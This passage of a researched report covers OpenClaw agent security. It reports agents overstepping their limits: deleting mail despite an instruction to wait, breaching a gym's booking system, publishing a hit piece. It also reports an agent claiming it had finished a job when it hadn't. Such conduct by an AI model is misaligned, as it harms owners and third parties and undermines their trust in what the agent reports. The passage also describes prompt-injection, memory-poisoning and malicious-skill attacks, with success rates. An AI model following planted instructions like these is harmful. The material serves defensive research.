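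The flaws had three recurring causes. First, OpenClaw sometimes failed to carry a user's permissions through a request with several steps. If a user with limited rights made a request and the agent handed part of it to another process, that process should have had the same limits, but sometimes it didn't. Second, OpenClaw had more than one internal name for the same thing, so a rule attached to one name could miss a request that used another. Third, the program sometimes checked one resource or action and then used a different one, which also caused the sandbox flaws that Cyera had reported in April.

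The reviewers also concluded that OpenClaw needs to recheck permission during long tasks. A program that checks only at the start will let a task continue after the owner has withdrawn access. Ordinary web software has a version of this problem, but it matters more for an agent, which may work for hours on a single request.

Severity ratings had fallen sharply since the winter. In Fort's table of who found what, about two-thirds of the flaws public in mid-February were high or critical, compared with 8% of the 24 from the review. Some of this drop is probably real improvement, since months of patching had removed the obvious flaws. Some may come from stricter rating, because Trail of Bits regards correcting inflated severities as part of its job. The two groups of flaws also came from different searches, so the change in ratings can't measure how much safer the code had become.

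OpenAI was not neutral as a sponsor, since it employs Steinberger and supports the project with computing. Its programme also supplied the models that searched for the flaws. Trail of Bits has its own reputation to protect, and a review meant only to flatter the project would be unlikely to confirm 24 flaws. However, the figures come from the project's account of the work.

### What a review of this kind leaves open

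The audit found 24 flaws in code that hundreds of earlier reports had already helped to correct, but it gives no total for the flaws it missed. If two independent teams searched the same version, the overlap between their lists would allow a rough estimate of how many flaws remained. Nobody has published such a comparison for OpenClaw.

The code has also kept changing. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) counts more than 80,000 commits, or recorded changes, by 26 August, an average of nearly 300 a day since Steinberger first published the program. OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1*, the notes for an October release, lists new ways to find installed skills, support for a new kind of app, and full backups. OpenClaw has since announced Multiplayer, which is meant to help people work together through the agent. That kind of sharing depends on each person's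 request carrying the right permissions, and the reviewers had just found repeated mistakes in how OpenClaw handles this.

On 26 September, stack.watch listed a new CVE in ClawHub, which is related to OpenClaw. ClawHub's preview of profile pictures could fetch an image from a network address that should have been blocked.

A patch also protects only the people who install it, and the scans in February found many outdated copies.

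## Controlled tests of prompt injection and corrupted memory

Prompt injection can succeed even when OpenClaw's own code has no flaws. Matvey Kukuy gave one of the first demonstrations on a working copy of OpenClaw. According to *OpenClaw and Moltbook* (Binns, 2026), Kukuy sent the agent an email containing a malicious instruction, which it immediately followed. Closing the Gateway would not have stopped the email, although Binns blames settings that leave a system open to the public.

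Snyk's *Your Clawdbot (OpenClaw) AI Assistant Has Shell Access and One Prompt Injection Away from Disaster* describes how the company's engineer Luca Beurer-Kellner used an email to attack an agent that had access to a mailbox. The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email* reports that the security company Zenity Labs used manipulated documents to take over OpenClaw agents and leave a permanent backdoor.

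Kukuy's demonstration proves that the whole attack can work, so the danger is more than theoretical. The text of a stranger's email reached the model, the model followed it as an instruction, and nothing in the software blocked the resulting action. But one success doesn't establish how often the attack would work, or whether a different model would have ignored the email.

### A public contest that nobody won

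In the largest public test, by contrast, every attempt failed. *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes an OpenClaw agent that used Claude Opus 4.6 and had access to a file containing a secret. Irarrázaval published the agent's email address on a forum for programmers and challenged readers to extract the secret. The agent had about 15 lines of instructions never to reveal the file or carry out commands from emails. In three days, 1,600 senders sent 4,000 emails, and the total later reached the 6,000 failed attempts mentioned earlier.

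The 6,000 failures would put the true success rate below about 0.05%, with 95% confidence, if those emails had been independent and typical attacks, but they were neither. After a few hundred emails, the agent began skipping messages as probable attacks, and it wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Most people sent one-off attempts, and he thinks a patient attacker who exchanged 20 messages with the agent would be more dangerous.

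The agent's task was also easier than managing a real mailbox, because its instructions named the one file it had to protect. An ordinary owner can't list every message that would be harmful to forward.

At the other extreme, The Decoder cites an audit with a tool called ZeroLeaks in which 91% of injection attacks succeeded. The article doesn't name the model or the attacks. An attack's success depends on the model, the owner's instructions and what the attacker wants the agent to do, so the two results don't contradict each other, and a single success rate for "OpenClaw" is almost meaningless.

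### Corrupting what the agent stores

Wang, Tu and colleagues (April 2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, tested attacks that change an agent's stored files first and cause harm later. They ran OpenClaw on a Mac Mini connected to Gmail, the payment service Stripe and local files. The researchers owned all the accounts, and Stripe was in test mode, so no money moved.

The researchers divided the agent's stored state into three parts. Capability means its skills, including any scripts they contain. Identity covers the files that describe the agent's character, its rules and its owner. Knowledge is the facts, preferences and habits the agent has recorded. In half of the knowledge tests, the researchers planted a false fact in the current conversation without changing the memory file, so the knowledge results don't measure persistent memory by itself.

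Six of the 12 scenarios involved leaking private data: login keys, customer records, the owner's location, a passport scan, confidential work emails and psychiatric notes. In the other six, the agent did something hard to undo, such as refunding customers, cancelling subscriptions, permanently deleting email or sending a message that ended a contract.

Most tests had two sessions. The researchers planted false or malicious material in the first, then sent a request that relied on it in the second. For example, they had the agent record that its owner regularly issued refunds in batches. When they later made a vague request for the usual refunds, the agent issued them without checking. An agent without the false record asked for confirmation.

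An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action without asking first. Refusals, questions and requests for confirmation counted as successful defences. The baseline used the same scenarios without any planted material, and even then the agent sometimes took the harmful action.

| What was corrupted | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
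| Nothing (baseline) | 26.7% | 36.7% | 25.0% | 10.0% |
| Knowledge | 89.2% | 83.3% | 80.8% | 44.2% |
| Identity | 85.4% | 75.4% | 63.1% | 33.1% |
| Capability | 88.5% | 71.5% | 57.7% | 55.4% |

Averaged over the four models, the attack success rate rose from a baseline of 24.6% to 74.4% with corrupted knowledge, 64.3% with corrupted identity and 68.3% with corrupted capability. Small differences between the models' baseline rates mean little. GPT-5.4's rate varied between runs with a standard deviation of 11.8 percentage points, so the test can't distinguish it from Sonnet 4.5.

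### The results for Opus 4.6, worked through

The researchers ran every case five times. In the 12 baseline cases, Opus 4.6 took the harmful action in six of 60 trials (10.0%). Attacks succeeded in 53 of 120 trials across the 24 knowledge cases. Identity and capability had 26 cases each, and attacks succeeded in 43 of 130 identity trials and 72 of 130 capability trials.

Skills containing a harmful script accounted for 70 of the 72 successful capability attacks on Opus 4.6. The agent ran the script in all 70 trials with such skills. OpenClaw doesn't require the model to read a script before running it, so the model's resistance to suspicious text didn't prevent these attacks. In the other 60 trials, the skill contained only written instructions, and the model followed them twice (3.3%). The 55.4% success rate in the table combines both kinds of skill.

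In the identity tests, Opus 4.6 accepted the planted change in 65.4% of attempts. When the researchers put the text into the files themselves, it led to the harmful action 60.8% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives about 40%, a little more than the 33.1% measured from start to finish. The difference may be because the researchers' text was more effective than the agent's own record of what it had been told.

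Written instructions in a skill succeeded 75.0% of the time with Sonnet 4.5, 40.0% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 35.0% with GPT-5.4 and 3.3% with Opus 4.6. Harmful scripts succeeded at least 98% of the time with every model except GPT-5.4, where the rate was 77.1% because it sometimes read the script and refused to run it.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the agent's structure, not in any particular model. The script results support this conclusion, but the text results support it less well because they differed greatly between models.

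These rates are better read as measuring what an attacker gains after getting something into the agent's files. They don't measure the chance that a hostile email will succeed, because the test program sent its prompts through Telegram, the kind of channel an owner uses, and the researchers installed the malicious skills themselves. OpenClaw's trust model already treats anyone who can do either as trusted.

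### What the defences achieved and cost

The researchers tried three defences on Sonnet 4.5, the model against which attacks succeeded most often. The first added facts to the memory file, for example that refunds are irreversible. The second added rules to the identity files, such as confirming before acting on an outside service. The third was a security skill called GuardianClaw, which gave the agent a checklist to go through before any action with serious consequences.

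| Defence on Sonnet 4.5 | Baseline | Knowledge corrupted | Identity corrupted | Capability corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 89.2% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| Safety facts in memory | 8.3% | 35.8% | 36.2% | 76.9% |
| Safety rules in identity files | 13.3% | 55.0% | 49.2% | 75.4% |
| GuardianClaw, loaded each session | 1.7% | 17.5% | 9.2% | 63.8% |

GuardianClaw worked best because it made the agent check the action itself, whatever the stored files contained, but it did little against scripts. Scripts made up 70 of the 130 capability trials, so a defence that stopped every written instruction but no scripts would leave an attack success rate of 54%.

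The security skill also had to be loaded at the start of each session. When the researchers only installed it, the agent didn't use it on its own, and attacks through corrupted knowledge succeeded 71.7% of the time, compared with 17.5% when it was loaded. An owner who installs a security skill and assumes it is running could be almost as exposed as before. The figures for all three defences cover only attacks, so they don't show how much ordinary work the defences would interrupt.

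The researchers did measure the effect on harmless changes for a fourth defence, which told the agent to show its owner any lasting change to its memory or identity files and wait for approval. On average across the four models, this defence cut the share of malicious changes the agent accepted from 87.0% to 5.0%, a reduction of 94%. The paper's abstract gives a reduction of 97%, which matches the best result, for GPT-5.4. The share of harmless changes accepted also fell, from 100% to between 0.5% and 13.2%, depending on the model.

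Wang and colleagues say this effectively freezes the agent's ability to learn, which seems too strong because the agent was supposed to wait for approval. The low rate of immediate changes is partly the defence working as intended, and in normal use the owner could approve the harmless changes. The main drawback would instead be a stream of questions, and an owner who got used to approving changes might approve a malicious one too.

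Later work suggests that the problem extended beyond these 12 scenarios. *AutoRedClaw* (October 2026) used automated attacks to build a test with 30 cases for each of five kinds of stored file. On OpenClaw, attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time on average, both at planting material and at triggering it. The rates for NemoClaw, a security-oriented version, were 56.2% and 50.9%. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was more resistant, but attacks succeeded more than 20% of the time and it lost much more functionality than OpenClaw.

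### From a stranger's message to the agent's files

Palo Alto Networks argued in January that a stranger's text could get into the agent's memory and cause harm later. *Your Agent, Their Asset* mainly tested whether corrupted memory could cause harm. IronCore Labs' *Prompt laundering* provides evidence that a stranger's text can get into memory in the first place. A tester sent malicious emails to an OpenClaw agent that used GPT-5.4, trying to make it forward private messages. The attacks failed, and in uncertain cases the agent correctly left the decision to its user. But it copied or summarised parts of the attacks in its daily memory files.

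An attack can therefore fail at first and still leave text that the agent will read later. *Bad Memory* (2026) found the same pattern with a newer model, though not specifically in OpenClaw. In tests that combined several attacks, Claude Opus 4.7 carried out the malicious instruction 18.3% of the time on average, but the planted text survived in 93.3% of trials. In one case the model recognised the planted rule and refused to follow it, but left the user to decide whether to delete it, so the rule remained in later sessions.

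*Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) combined prompt injection and corrupted memory in one attack. The test connected an OpenClaw agent, running Gemini 3.1 Pro in the default configuration, to a public Discord channel. An outsider posted an image containing hidden instructions, and the agent overwrote one of the files it reads as trusted context. A later message from the outsider led the agent to run the outsider's code. The project advises against letting strangers talk to the agent, but an image can also arrive as an email attachment.

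In separate tests of the models, their method produced a malicious tool call at least 47% of the time with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It sometimes worked where plain-text attacks had failed. The program kept adjusting each image until one worked or it ran out of attempts, so these rates measure success over repeated attempts, not the chance that a single image will succeed. They may be closer to what a determined attacker could achieve.

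### Agents of Chaos

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a less structured test. For two weeks in February, twenty AI researchers tried to break six OpenClaw agents in any way they liked. Four agents used Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each ran on its own virtual machine and had an email account, access to a Discord server and unrestricted use of the command line. The aim was to find out which failures were possible, and the study gives no failure rates.

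The most widely reported failure began when a researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep a password secret. Ash mentioned that the secret existed, and the researcher told it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting mail, so after repeated requests it wiped its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone. The message was still on the mail provider's server, and Ash's owner had to set up its email again.

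Other agents gave away private information. One called Jarvis refused to provide a social security number from an email, then handed over the whole email, including the number, bank details and medical information. A researcher who wasn't Ash's owner claimed to have an urgent technical problem and got a list of 124 emails, then the text of nine. The agents that used Opus 4.6 also ran commands and listed files for people who weren't their owner.

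Some attacks exploited weak identity checks. When a researcher took the owner's display name in an existing channel, Ash detected that the account number didn't match. But it accepted the same false name in a new private channel. According to The Decoder, the researcher then had it delete its memory files and reassign administrator rights.

In another case, Ash saved a link to a set of rules it had written with an outsider. The outsider later edited the rules, and Ash followed the new version. It tried to get other agents to shut down and shared the corrupted rules with one of them. The edits corrupted Ash's memory without any change to its memory file after the first day, because the file contained only the link.

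One researcher also succeeded through persistence, by making an agent "feel" guilty about an earlier privacy breach. The Bau Lab (2026), which ran the study, counted more than 12 refusals before the agent gave in. Two agents kept a conversation going for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. But the agents resisted disguised instructions, images with hidden text and false claims of special permission, and they refused to forge an email. *Repeat-After-Me* later succeeded with images, so a few failed attempts are weak evidence that agents can resist a type of attack.

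### Steinberger's objection

Steinberger replied on OpenClaw's blog that the researchers had run the agents with administrator rights ("sudo mode"), guardrails disabled and no sandboxing, then written as if this were the default setup. He also pointed out that the study had broken the rule of one trusted person per agent.

The first version of the paper disclosed the unrestricted command line and the administrator rights that some agents had, but not that these differed from the default. Shapira and colleagues later added this. They also added that their setup "does not implement the OpenClaw security recommendations", under which agents are not for use by several people, and they now call it a "homebrewed" system for multiple agents and users. They conceded more than Steinberger reported, since his description of the change mentions only the guardrails.

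The researchers replied that real users often bypass permission prompts to avoid constant interruptions, according to de Boer in *AI Agents Crumble Under Guilt Trips, Northeastern Study Reveals*. Wired's *OpenClaw Agents Can Be Guilt-Tripped Into Self-Sabotage* adds that no technical restriction stops an owner from letting several people talk to one agent.

Steinberger's strongest point is that in an ordinary installation, most chat channels would have stopped a stranger's message before it reached the agent. The commands the agent ran for outsiders, the endless conversation and the guilt campaign are therefore weak evidence of the risk to someone who uses OpenClaw alone, but they remain relevant to anyone who puts an agent in a shared channel.

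His point about sandboxing is weaker, since OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default. Administrator rights are not the default, but they don't explain the most serious leaks, because an agent needs no special rights to forward an email from a mailbox it already manages.

Three findings hold up fairly well against the objection. An agent may report that it has finished a job when it hasn't, which could easily mislead an owner working alone. It may also refuse to reveal a sensitive detail and then send the whole document that contains it. This matters even with one trusted user, because an agent that answers email deals with strangers all the time. Finally, an instruction stored as a link can change after the agent has accepted it. Like Kukuy's email, all three findings show that these failures can happen, but the study can't show how common they are.

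### Tests of related products

*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) compared OpenClaw with five commercial versions of it (AutoClaw, QClaw, KimiClaw, MaxClaw and ArkClaw) in more than 1,200 rounds of hostile interaction, ranging from initial probing to data theft. According to a summary by Zheng, Tan and Lin in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026), all six products had significant weaknesses, and the agents were much riskier than the same models used on their own.

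One reason was that the agents often treated requests to explore a network or list running programs as normal troubleshooting. This is understandable, because an owner with a broken computer would make the same requests. An attack that succeeds at this stage is therefore less alarming than one that steals data, and an overall success rate that combines the two would be hard to interpret.

Zheng and colleagues also cite three narrower tests of OpenClaw. Shan and colleagues found that its default protections stopped an average of 17% of attacks across 47 scenarios. Tan and colleagues planted backdoors in the agent's workspace over several steps and succeeded 95.5% of the time, even with models that strongly resisted single-message attacks. An agent can also do harm without an attacker. A different Chen and colleagues audited recorded sessions and judged 58.9% of the agent's behaviour safe overall,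 but none of it when the user's intention was ambiguous.

### Whether stronger models resist better

Stronger models generally resist planted text better. Attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded least often under every condition of the stored-state test, and Irarrázaval thinks the model's strength is probably why nobody won his contest. Willison (2026) wrote in June that the companies' training against injection seemed to be making attacks much harder. He still advised against using an agent where one successful attack could do irreversible damage.

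Tests of models released since the summer found a similar pattern, though they didn't use OpenClaw. *Divide and Inject* (2026) split malicious instructions into fragments that the agent had to put together. In an email setting, the attack succeeded 70.4% of the time with GPT-4.1, 66.7% with GPT-5.1 and 37.0% with GPT-5.6-Luna. In the workplace chat app Slack, the rate fell from 88.9% with the oldest model to zero with the newest. Judging from the percentages, each figure seems to be based on only a few dozen attempts, but the improvement is large. Email remained the weakest setting for the newest model, which matters because people install OpenClaw to handle their mail.

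In November, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared 11 open models on two tests of instructions hidden in emails, web pages and other material. Kimi K3, a successor to the model behind four of the agents in *Agents of Chaos*, followed the hidden instructions in 0.0% and 0.2% of trials. DeepSeek V4 Flash followed them in 17.9% and 10.0%, while its update, V4.1 Flash, never did. But not all recent models are this resistant, as Inkling 1T had rates above 43%. Reflection's own model, Beam, scored 3.1% and 3.6%, worse than several competitors, so the company is unlikely to have designed the tests to favor it.

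*INFUSE* (2026) found a less regular pattern among slightly older models. GPT-5 followed planted instructions in 26.3% of trials, compared with 12.6% for GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. Claude Haiku 4.5 also followed them in 8.4% of trials, but it completed only 52.6% of its users' tasks when under attack, down from 75.0%, so an attacker who can't take over an agent may still be able to stop it from doing its job.

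A better model also doesn't help when the harmful instructions are in a script it never reads. Opus 4.6, the most resistant model in the stored-state test, ran every malicious script. Choosing a better model therefore protects an owner against some hostile emails but not against a skill that contains a malicious script.

This evidence fits the project's position that prompt injection remains unsolved but users should still pick a strong model. At Kimi K3's rate of 0.2%, an attacker making 500 independent attempts would succeed once on average.

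## Incidents reported by users and investigators

Most controlled tests of OpenClaw used accounts that researchers had created. Outside the laboratory, owners have reported harm from agents in daily use, and security companies have found agents' keys and files accessible to strangers. In some cases, the agent causes harm without an attacker because it loses its owner's instructions, interprets them too broadly, or acts because of a wrong setting. In others, an outsider exploits the agent, its files or a service it uses. Leaks belong with the attacks because they make attacks possible. Keeping strangers away from an agent doesn't prevent its mistakes, but narrowing its permissions limits the damage from both mistakes and attacks.

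### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, described OpenClaw's best-documented mistake in a post on X on 22 February 2026 (the 23rd in some reports). She ran OpenClaw on a Mac Mini and sent it instructions through WhatsApp. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent was already archiving old mail from some accounts when she asked it to check a personal inbox as well and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to."

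The agent began clearing the inbox without asking. In *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*, Landymore quotes messages in which the agent planned to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its keep list. Yue used her phone to tell it repeatedly to stop, with no effect. She then ran to the Mac Mini and killed the processes.

Yue blamed compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and the contents of a large inbox count towards that limit along with the chat. When the text approaches the limit, the agent replaces older material with a shorter summary, which can leave things out. Yue said her instruction to wait was lost this way. Goldman (2026) reported in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. But a small inbox would rarely fill the model's context, so that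 test was unlikely to reveal the problem.

Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, and it replied that it did and that it had violated the instruction. This reply is weak evidence against her explanation, because a model composes such an answer from the text in its context, and her question had just put the instruction back there.

The agent then saved Yue's instruction as a permanent rule in its long-term memory file, which compaction does not alter, but the rule works only if the model follows it. Read-only access to the mailbox would have been a firmer safeguard, because the agent could have suggested deletions but not made them. Readers told Yue that OpenClaw treats a message containing only "stop" as a built-in command. The messages she published all contained other words, so OpenClaw may have passed them to the model as ordinary chat.

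Accounts of the loss differ. Goldman wrote that the agent deleted Yue's entire inbox. In its message, the agent mentioned "hundreds" of emails, some trashed and some archived. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* records only an attempt to delete. Archived mail still exists, and mail services usually keep trashed messages for a while, so Yue may have permanently lost little or nothing.

Yue's case is well documented for a personal account. She gave her name, published screenshots and admitted to a "rookie mistake" in her own field. But the many articles about it are all based on her posts, so they don't independently confirm it. Neither does the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press reports that also traces back to her posts.

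Long tasks also give an agent more chances to go wrong. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, told Goldman that a system with 95% accuracy on each step "becomes chaotic" over 20 steps. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all 20 steps right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

### Messages that owners did not send

Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, started using OpenClaw at the end of January for a daily news digest. After he gave it access to iMessage, it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife, and others to random contacts, according to Bloomberg's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (4 February 2026). The reported harm was annoyance and embarrassment. The case shows what permission to send messages can lead to, but the article doesn't give a technical cause.

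In The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026), a full reprint of Bloomberg's article, Steinberger replied that the software was "simply not done yet" and was meant for "tech savvy people" who understood the risks of language models. He attributed the main security breaches to users who hadn't read the project's guidelines. Boyd could write his own security patches for OpenClaw, and Yue works on AI safety, so technical skill was evidently not enough to prevent either accident.

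An undated first-person account on the website Boxmining traces the strange automated replies that the writer's girlfriend woke up to back to OpenClaw's check on unknown senders. The writer had moved his agent from WhatsApp to Discord and thought he had disconnected WhatsApp. While he slept, the agent tried to reconnect to it. The check then treated his girlfriend as a stranger, and each message she sent triggered a pairing request from his side of the conversation. The model had little to do with the replies, and a stronger one would probably not have prevented them. The account is plausible, but the writer is its only source.

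### Jack Luo's dating profile

Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student in California, wanted to explore what his agent could do, but his order to join Moltbook, the social network for agents, and other platforms was too broad. The agent created a profile for him on MoltMatch, a site where agents look for partners for their owners, and began screening candidates. According to The Star's *Hot bots* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP from 13 February, Luo was looking for love but had not expected the agent to do this. He thought the profile did not show who he really was.

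Luo had no matches and lost no money, but he lost control over how he appeared to strangers. The agent probably needed little more than web access and some knowledge of him. AFP interviewed Luo, so the case is reasonably well attested, although his recollection is the only evidence of what he told the agent. The "other platforms" in his instructions could include a dating site, so the agent acted without explicit direction but did not disobey him.

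AFP also examined the site's most popular profiles. One, under the name June Wu, used photographs of June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia who had no AI agent and didn't use dating apps. Andy Chun of Hong Kong Polytechnic University thought a person had probably linked an agent to a fake X account with her pictures. If he is right, someone used an agent for ordinary impersonation, and the case is weak evidence of how agents act on their own.

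In the same report, David Krueger of the University of Montreal raised the question of liability, asking whether an agent misbehaved because of poor design or because its user told it to. Luo's case involved both, since his order was loose and OpenClaw's default setup doesn't make an agent ask before it acts in its owner's name. At a trade fair in Barcelona in March, Kate Crawford of the University of Southern California used Yue's case to argue for an audit trail that would show what went wrong and who was responsible. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes her complaint that companies escape blame by saying the algorithm did it.

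### Harm to people who never installed it

An agent's mistakes can also harm people who have no control over its settings. In February, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the Python charting library Matplotlib, rejected code from an OpenClaw agent. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer* reports that the agent published an article defending the code and accusing him of discrimination and hypocrisy, then backtracked and apologized. The agent used its ability to post publicly, and the harm was to Shambaugh's reputation. Because the article was public, its existence is easier to verify than that of a private incident, but its text alone isn't enough to determine how much of the idea came from the agent's owner.

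*An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (Bonk, 2026) covered an August case in which an agent was said to have removed another person from a waiting list. Its user had asked it to book a class, and it was trying to move that user up the list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*. This was a security breach for the gym, although the user had not intended any harm. The seriousness of the intrusion is uncertain because "hacked" can mean anything from defeating a login to sending a request that the gym's website should have refused.

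### The Moltbook database

On 31 January, 404 Media reported that a misconfigured database let anyone take control of any agent's account on Moltbook. O'Reilly had found the agents' keys there, according to Gizmodo. The security company Wiz found the fault independently, and its *Hacking Moltbook* lists 1.5 million authentication tokens, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Wiz also found 29,631 addresses of people who had signed up for a planned product, but its post doesn't make clear whether the 35,000 includes them.

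Moltbook's database lacked the rules that should have limited what each visitor could read and change. OpenClaw's own code did not contribute to the fault. Matt Schlicht, who created Moltbook, had said that AI wrote all of the site's code. Wiz first contacted him on the evening of 31 January, and the last gap was closed a little over three hours later.

A stolen token would have let a stranger post and send messages as someone's agent on Moltbook, but not open the owner's mailbox or Gateway. The 1.5 million tokens belonged to agents registered by only about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each, so the leak affected far fewer than 1.5 million people. The private conversations were a more serious exposure for those people because some contained keys to other services, including OpenAI keys in plain text, which a thief could have used without further access to Moltbook.

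Outsiders could also change what agents read. Wiz could still edit an existing post after the first repairs hid the private data. Many agents checked the site about every half hour, so an attacker could have exposed thousands of them to hostile instructions by editing one popular post. Wiz made only a harmless test edit and reported no malicious ones.

The exposure is very well documented, with independent discoveries, a published timeline and a confirmed fix. There is no similarly strong evidence that anyone stole data. Wiz deleted the data it had accessed and did not report evidence that anyone else had copied it.

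### Credential files copied by malware

Malware on an owner's computer can steal OpenClaw's credentials without involving the agent. Hudson Rock, a company that tracks data stolen by malware, found one computer where an infostealer (password-stealing malware) had copied the owner's OpenClaw files. VPN Central's *Infostealer Malware Targets OpenClaw AI Secrets First Time* dates the theft to 13 February 2026.

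The stolen data included the Gateway's token, the private key that identified the owner's device, the agent's memory files and the text that set its character. Hudson Rock warned that a thief could use the token to connect to the Gateway if its port was open to the internet. It expected the memory files to contain records of private messages and calendar events. Hudson Rock did not report that anyone had used the stolen data.

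Hudson Rock's Alon Gal told The Hacker News (2026) that the malware was probably a variant of Vidar, an off-the-shelf infostealer active since late 2018. It had no component designed for OpenClaw and collected files by type and folder name. *Infostealers Target OpenClaw AI Configuration Files* (Underhill, 2026) went too far in describing a general trend, since the evidence came from a single machine. Hudson Rock called the find inadvertent, but it also gave OpenClaw's folder as an example of what the malware searched for. If the folder's name was on the malware's list, someone had added it deliberately.

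Hudson Rock's report does not explain how the malware reached the computer. Malicious skills on ClawHub spread infostealers at about the same time, but nothing connects them with this infection.

### Access for sale

On 22 February, a user of the criminal marketplace BreachForums advertised control of a computer belonging to the chief executive of a small British automation company. Writing for Cato Networks three days later, Simonovich (2026) described the listing in *When OpenClaw, Your AI Personal Assistant, Becomes the Backdoor*. For $25,000 in cryptocurrency, the seller offered the company's database, the executive's conversations with his OpenClaw agent, a Telegram bot token and keys to a share-trading account. The executive had also told the agent about his family and hobbies, which a buyer could have used to deceive him or the people around him.

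Simonovich argues that the agent had already done a thief's research by gathering all this in one place. That seems right for any thief who got into such a machine. But his title overstates his evidence, because the listing as he describes it doesn't show that the seller got in through OpenClaw. The seller could have broken in some other way and found the agent's files afterwards.

The evidence for the sale is weak. The seller had joined the forum that month and had no reputation score, and Simonovich doesn't mention checking with the company that the access was real. His article also wrongly describes the more than 30,000 installations in Bitsight's scan as "actively compromised".

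### What the cases can and cannot measure

| Case, 2026 | Access involved | Reported loss | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boyd, late January or early February | iMessage | Over 500 unwanted messages | His account to Bloomberg |
| Luo, reported 13 February | Probably web access | An unwanted dating profile | His account to AFP |
| Yue, 22 February | Email, with permission to delete | Hundreds of emails trashed or archived | Her account and screenshots |
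| Shambaugh, February | Public posting | Damage to reputation | A published article |
| Gym booking, August | A gym's booking system | Another person's place on a list | Press reports |
| Moltbook, 31 January | An open database | Tokens, addresses and messages exposed | Independent finders and a repair |
| Copied files, 13 February | Malware on the computer | Keys and memory files | Hudson Rock |
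| Access for sale, 22 February | Control of the computer | Company and personal data, if genuine | A new seller's claim |

Yue's case report establishes that this failure happens and traces how it happened, which is useful to anyone who relies on a chat message to restrain an agent. It can't show how often such failures happen, because nobody knows how many there have been or how many people or tasks were at risk. If 100 owners had lost mail as Yue did, the rate would be one in 1,000 among 100,000 users, but one in 10,000 among a million.

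The published cases are also unrepresentative. Yue's post drew close to 10 million views largely because of her job, and the same accident might never have reached a newspaper if it had happened to someone in an unrelated job. Successful errands get less attention. Bret Greenstein, an executive at the consulting firm West Monroe, told Goldman that his agent had arranged a dry-cleaning pickup by email and checked a doorbell camera to confirm it. Researchers have also studied Reddit posts about OpenClaw, but users choose what to post there too.

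Public reports probably overrepresent mistakes relative to attacks. An owner quickly notices 500 strange messages or an emptying inbox and can talk about it freely. Misuse of a stolen token is harder to spot, and a company that discovers a break-in has reasons to keep quiet. Michael Freeman of the security company Armis told Bloomberg in February that attackers had entered some of his customers' systems through OpenClaw, but he gave no details, so these cases can't be counted even if his statement is true.

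### Whether prompt injection has led to a large theft

As far as published reports show, nobody had confirmed a large theft from an OpenClaw user through prompt injection by early December 2026. In the closest case, which is also the largest reported loss, a researcher in OpenAI's Codex group claimed he lost $450,000 after giving an OpenClaw agent its own X account and cryptocurrency wallet. According to Landymore, a stranger begged the agent for money in a reply, and it gave away all its tokens.

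The stranger seems to have asked openly, without posing as the owner, so this was persuasion more than prompt injection in the usual sense. It still illustrates the concern behind the warnings, since a stranger's text was enough to make the agent spend its owner's money. The amount is the researcher's own claim, and a seller can receive much less than a cryptocurrency token's quoted value.

Prompt injection played a part in a real attack that installed OpenClaw for people who hadn't asked for it. According to Krebs on Security, an attacker hid an instruction in a bug report for Cline, an AI coding assistant, on 28 January, and an automated system that sorted the reports followed it. After exploiting further weaknesses, the attacker got a malicious package into an official Cline update, which installed OpenClaw with full system access on thousands of machines. The injection targeted Cline's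 system rather than OpenClaw, and Krebs doesn't report any money stolen through the unwanted copies.

The lack of a confirmed theft is modest good news. Irarrázaval's contest suggests that single hostile emails seldom defeat a strong model with clear instructions. Malicious skills and ordinary malware also gave criminals easier methods. But a theft of this kind would be hard to recognise. In June, Jason Weitzman, a former information security director, found hundreds of euros in fraudulent gift card purchases and blamed a third-party skill for Claude. Maxwell (2026), in *East Bay Man Says His Bank Account Was Hacked Via Claude Add-On*, reported that Anthropic denied responsibility but agreed to reimburse him after journalists asked about it. Weitzman's case didn't involve OpenClaw, but the cause remained in dispute even though the victim was knowledgeable and the loss was visible.

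An OpenClaw owner may have better evidence, because the saved transcripts can contain both the hostile text and the commands that followed. Owners who suspect a theft can preserve this evidence by copying the transcripts before they wipe the machine.

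## How users, employers and governments responded

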